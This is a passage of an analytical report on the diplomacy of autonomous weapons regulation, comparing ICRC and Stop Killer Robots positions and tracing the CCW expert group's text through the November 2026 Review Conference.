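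The ICRC's proposals were narrower in scope than the campaign's and, as Scharre pointed out to Defense One, fell short of the total ban that some advocacy groups had sought. The campaign wanted a treaty to cover the police as well as armies, and it worried about how people would come to treat automated decisions across society. The ICRC argued mainly from IHL, which applies only in armed conflict. That gap has since narrowed. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warned that police and security forces might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons, probably in breach of human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort. It proposed a ban that would apply "in all circumstances".

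On the weapons that would remain legal, however, the ICRC suggested stricter limits. If an enemy used a civilian lorry to carry ammunition, the ICRC's suggested limit to objects that are military by nature would rule out an autonomous attack on it, and its suggested limit on situations could rule out any autonomous attack with civilians nearby. The ICRC offered the limit on targets only as an example in 2021 but has since made it a firm demand. Neither limit appears in the campaign's 2019 paper or its 2021 guide. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* asks instead for rules that make users understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to predict its effects. An army that met this standard could attack the lorry with an autonomous weapon. Calling the ICRC's position narrower is therefore misleading about what it would allow armies to do.

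### Neutrality and advocacy

The organisations differed more in method than in their aims. The ICRC works with governments and their armed forces, and Maurer presented the recommendations as a way to help states find "possible avenues of convergence". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints* excerpts later remarks in which Spoljaric said that asking for new binding rules was "not a call we make often, or lightly". The campaign often makes such calls, and has organised petitions and a pledge for parliamentarians, lobbied Google over its military work, and publicly blamed Russia and the United States for blocking talks.

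Maurer and the campaign differed over measures short of a treaty. Maurer was willing to support a political declaration alongside a treaty, and offered to help with the CCW's work on a "normative and operational framework". Docherty had called that framework an "intentionally ambiguous goal" that distracted states from a treaty. In *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), about seven weeks after Maurer's speech, the campaign told CCW members that they already had principles and declarations and should now negotiate law.

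The campaign and the ICRC also reacted differently to the report that the GGE adopted in May 2023. The campaign called it "hollow". In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), the ICRC said that the report's non-binding prohibitions and limits "could form the basis for new international rules", though states would need to make them more specific. The campaign's criticism was a fair warning that the report obliged no one to do anything, but the ICRC's reading was more useful to diplomats who had to keep working with the text.

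The ICRC's neutrality did not always give it better access than campaigners had. According to the campaign, when the May 2023 session continued informally past its official end, Russia asked that both civil society and the ICRC leave the room.

In their 2021 responses, Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and the campaign did not criticise the ICRC for asking too little, and no such criticism from other campaigners has come to light. They had grounds to do so, since Maurer welcomed political declarations and said little about policing. But the ICRC had endorsed the ban on targeting people, which Moyes called the campaign's "clearest moral line", and campaigners gained more by citing the ICRC than by criticising it. The campaign's 2021 guide cites both the ICRC's legal concerns and its call for a treaty. The lack of public criticism shows that the alliance was valuable to campaigners, but it is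 weaker evidence of what they thought in private.

### Whether to leave the CCW

The campaign and the ICRC differed most over where to negotiate. Docherty wrote in 2020 that a strong treaty would "likely require leaving the CCW", because a few military powers could use the consensus rule to stop or weaken anything there. States could go to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, or a group of willing states could negotiate on their own, as they had over landmines and cluster munitions. In May 2021 Human Rights Watch also suggested a new process, and Article 36 wanted one if the Review Conference did not move directly to negotiations.

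Maurer asked CCW members to act and did not criticise any forum, while Stop Killer Robots gave the CCW until December. When the Review Conference failed to open negotiations, the campaign accused a minority of states of using the consensus rule to "hold the majority of states hostage". By 2024 the campaign wanted a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

If a treaty were negotiated outside the CCW, the states most likely to build these weapons might not join it. Docherty argued that it would influence them anyway. But staying in the CCW puts at risk the demand that the campaign and the ICRC share most closely, a ban on targeting people. In August 2026 the GGE's draft text contained no such ban and no longer included a limit to objects that are military by nature. Both organisations nevertheless accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations and hoped to add the ban later. This was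 risky, because the states that had kept the ban out of the draft could do so again in a CCW negotiation.

By then the campaign had become more flexible about the forum. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called the choice of forum "less important than starting the process itself". It asked the November Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate a CCW protocol within a year, much as the ICRC did, and counted 130 countries in favour of a treaty. Unlike the ICRC, the campaign also published a fallback based on Article 8 of the convention, which lets any member propose a protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other members for their views. If a majority agrees (65 states, by the campaign's count), the convention requires a negotiating conference open to all countries.

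The Review Conference ended without a mandate, and the talks will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The fallback therefore matters in practice, but it may not avoid the veto. Article 8 lets a majority call a conference, but the conference must adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority determined to ban weapons that target people might still have to do so in a separate treaty.

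## From the 2023 joint appeal to the 2026 Review Conference

After the 2021 Review Conference refused to open negotiations, supporters of a treaty put more pressure on the CCW from outside. On 5 October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, Maurer's successor at the ICRC, issued a joint appeal to world leaders. They asked governments to start negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons and to finish by 2026, whereas Maurer had set no deadline.

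### How the appeal differed from the 2021 recommendations

Guterres and Spoljaric kept Maurer's structure of two bans and a set of limits but reworded all of it. In 2021 the ICRC wanted to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In the appeal, they shortened this to weapons whose effects "cannot be predicted" and gave the example of weapons controlled by machine-learning algorithms, which they called "fundamentally unpredictable". The ICRC had previously said only that machine learning worried it most. The example is easier to apply than "sufficiently", but it is arguably too broad. Software that learned to recognise warships during training, and has not changed since, may behave quite predictably on an empty stretch of sea.

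On the second ban, Guterres and Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". They wanted international law to prohibit machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement. Read literally, this wording could cover a weapon that destroys a crewed tank, which the 2021 ban left out. The ICRC probably did not intend to widen the ban, because its 2026 working paper still lists tanks among the objects that autonomous weapons might attack.

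The appeal's limits on other weapons were close to Maurer's. They covered where, when and for how long armed forces use a weapon, its types of target, the scale of force, supervision and deactivation. But the appeal left out the two strictest examples from 2021, which limited targets to objects that are military by nature and limited use to places where there are no civilians.

Guterres and Spoljaric added the security argument that leaders may be more willing to start a war if they believe autonomous weapons make it less risky for their own forces.

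### Three votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and later adopted two more. The Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, voted on each draft before the full Assembly did. Both have the same member countries, but attendance varies, so the totals differ. Votes are given as for, against and abstaining.

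| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Opponents in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

None of the resolutions required anyone to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 the Assembly stressed that the problem was urgent and asked Guterres to report on the views of governments and others. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York, which took place over two days in May 2025 and let countries outside the CCW take part. In 2025 the Assembly went further and called on CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

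A state could vote yes and still oppose a treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and a government could want a report or a meeting without wanting new law. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, then argued in its contribution to Guterres's report that existing law was adequate. It voted no in 2025, when the text mentioned negotiations. The vote totals therefore overstate support for a treaty. In 2025, 164 countries voted yes, but only about 100 backed binding rules at the Review Conference a year later.

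### How the GGE wrote its text

In November 2023 CCW members gave the GGE a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...". The last phrase allowed opponents of a treaty to help draft a text that could become one. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. In den Bosch said in March 2026 that Guterres's deadline would realistically be missed, ThePrint reported.

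Support for negotiating on the basis of this text grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 supporting countries in September 2025. A year later there were 76, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the 128. The same project counted 130 countries that had at some time supported a binding instrument, but some of these are outside the CCW and have no say in its decisions.

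On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal. They called the GGE's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations and asked the November conference to launch them. That month the ICRC also submitted a working paper on the draft report of July. It wanted the GGE to keep four things:

- the definition of an autonomous weapon;
- the prohibitions, especially on using weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires;
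- the detailed measures for human judgement and control;
- the requirements for testing, predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

The ICRC also proposed two additions. One would allow autonomous weapons to target only military objectives by nature, a rule found in earlier versions of the rolling text. The other would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It is more precise than the 2021 version because it describes what sets the weapon off. The ICRC also supported the ban on the grounds that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify such weapons.

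### What survived on 4 September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on the last evening of its mandate, after major late changes. UNODA lists a revised draft circulated the day before. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that the GGE had deleted important paragraphs. Delegations gave their assessments the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an unofficial, machine-generated transcript of that meeting.

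| ICRC recommendation of 2021 | July 2026 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires, plus duties of predictability and reliability | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The explicit references to predictability and reliability are gone |
| Ban weapons that target people | Absent | Apparently absent |
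| Limit targets, for example to objects military by nature | That limit removed | Apparently not restored |
| Require human supervision and the ability to intervene | Human judgement and control, with detailed measures | Control and human judgement, with a baseline of measures |

The final week's changes weakened the first recommendation most. Brazil said that the GGE had removed the references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, and that the report no longer recognised the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Brazil considers that prohibition part of existing IHL. In den Bosch described what remained as a requirement that people can understand "the use and anticipated effects" of the weapons in different circumstances. That requirement names only the first of the ICRC's three 2021 tests (understood,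 predicted and explained), and it supports measures to reduce risk rather than a ban.

The general ban on indiscriminate weapons remained in force, but the deletion removed the agreed sentence that would have linked it to autonomous weapons. Opponents of new law should have found this recommendation the easiest to accept, since it mostly clarified the law they already relied on.

The final report almost certainly omits the ban on targeting people. The ban was missing from the July draft, and none of the delegations that praised the report's contents said that the final session had added it. Panama regretted the loss of "ethical considerations", and Cuba said that the GGE had deleted them. The case for the ban is mainly ethical, so a text that avoids ethics gives it little support.

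Human control won more support. Every government that discussed it at length accepted it in some form, including Russia, which wanted each state to choose its own methods. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance, although its policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Italy noted that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". That wording allows a commander to set the terms of an attack beforehand and not watch it happen, whereas the ICRC wanted users to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it in time.

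Governments disagreed even about whether the result was a two-tier text. France and Spain said that it combined prohibitions with regulations, while Cuba regretted that it did not. They were probably applying different standards. Just before the adoption, Turkey said that wherever the text uses "must", it reflects duties a state already has and creates no new ones. On that reading, the report can contain prohibitions without banning anything that IHL does not already ban, as in the draft articles that the United States and its allies submitted in 2023.

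The GGE also agreed for the first time on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or intended purpose. The difficult part was the phrase "specific group of targets". If personnel identify a particular formation of tanks and send a weapon against it, they have chosen a specific group. If they give the weapon a category, such as any tank in the area, and it selects which ones to attack, the weapon falls under the definition. The definition is close to the ICRC's idea that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, but may be narrower. A weapon that selects individual tanks within a formation identified by its user seems to fall outside the GGE's definition, even though nobody has chosen the particular tank it hits.

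France listed subjects the report had left out, including legal reviews of modified weapons, testing, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The ICRC had already warned about that ability in 2021.

### What governments wanted next

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group would continue. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore circulated a paper with options ranging from extending the existing mandate to using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority call a conference.

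Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Most of them specified a binding instrument or a new protocol. Brazil said that merely continuing to deliberate was "not an acceptable outcome". Panama suggested that the GGE should meet for no more than five days if it got another mandate like the last one. Switzerland also aimed for a binding instrument, but it was open to a package combining binding rules with political commitments.

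Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. India asked for more time to deliberate and for countries to share how they were applying the agreed elements at home. The United States proposed a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It did not rule out an instrument and described the work needed to develop one. Most of that work would be clarifying how existing IHL applies, which the United States had also wanted to do first in 2023 and 2024.

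Singapore made the best practical case for waiting. It shared the hope for binding rules but doubted that a treaty would work if the countries with the most capable weapons stayed out. Austria replied in effect that more discussion would not settle what the last week of talks had left open. Singapore's point is a reason to keep the military powers involved, but it does not show that more time would change their minds. They had already been discussing the subject in Geneva since 2014.

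Britain, France and Germany took less definite positions than either camp. Britain wanted a mandate that built on the report and could "command broad support", and did not mention negotiations or a treaty. France said the mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but that France would work towards whatever could win consensus. Germany spoke of deepening work on "a meaningful instrument". At this meeting, none of the three called for a legally binding instrument or opposed one. France and Germany had shifted somewhat since 2021, when they proposed a political agreement, and now accepted an instrument whose legal form was open.

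### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to Farge's (2026) Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*.

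Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the conference had to cancel some formal meetings, which left less time for a decision that needed everyone's agreement. Diplomats told Farge that negotiators spent hours of the final night on a few words, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

One of the disputed words was "negotiate". Thöni told the news agency AFP that some countries had objected to it and that the conference had settled on "elaborate" instead. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the members agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

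The substitution matters less than it might seem, because elaborating an instrument means writing one, and a text can become a treaty whatever its drafters call the process. The mandate has moved from elaborating "possible measures" in 2021 to formulating "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now to elaborating the instrument itself. In 2021 the United States worried that even the word "instrument" implied a treaty, but it has since accepted the word twice. The instrument's open legal status matters a great deal, because a government can spend two years drafting and then insist on a political declaration, and the consensus rule allows it to block anything stronger.

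### Conflicting verdicts

The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" and a mandate to begin drafting. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, reported only a "minimal consensus". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a post on a Swiss law professor's blog, reproduces both assessments. Thöni told reporters that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world.

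Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said that it set no clear path to a binding instrument. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, argued that the delay put civilians at risk because armed forces were already using the technology. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing". A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing" but "could have been much worse".

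These judgements differ mostly in their point of comparison. The Swiss government compared the mandate with more than ten years of talks that had never produced an instruction to draft an instrument, while campaigners compared it with what about 100 countries had asked for that week. The campaigners' comparison is the better test of whether the 2023 appeal succeeded, because Guterres and Spoljaric had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

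In August, the ICRC asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. On 18 November, while the conference was under way, it warned governments to act at once if they wanted people to keep meaningful control over force. The conference instead agreed to a drafting process that may run a year longer and need not result in law.

The ban on targeting people may face another obstacle. Thöni told AFP that the coming work should establish "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which can be regulated instead. If governments take this to mean only existing law, they will have little reason to consider a ban that the ICRC bases mainly on ethics.
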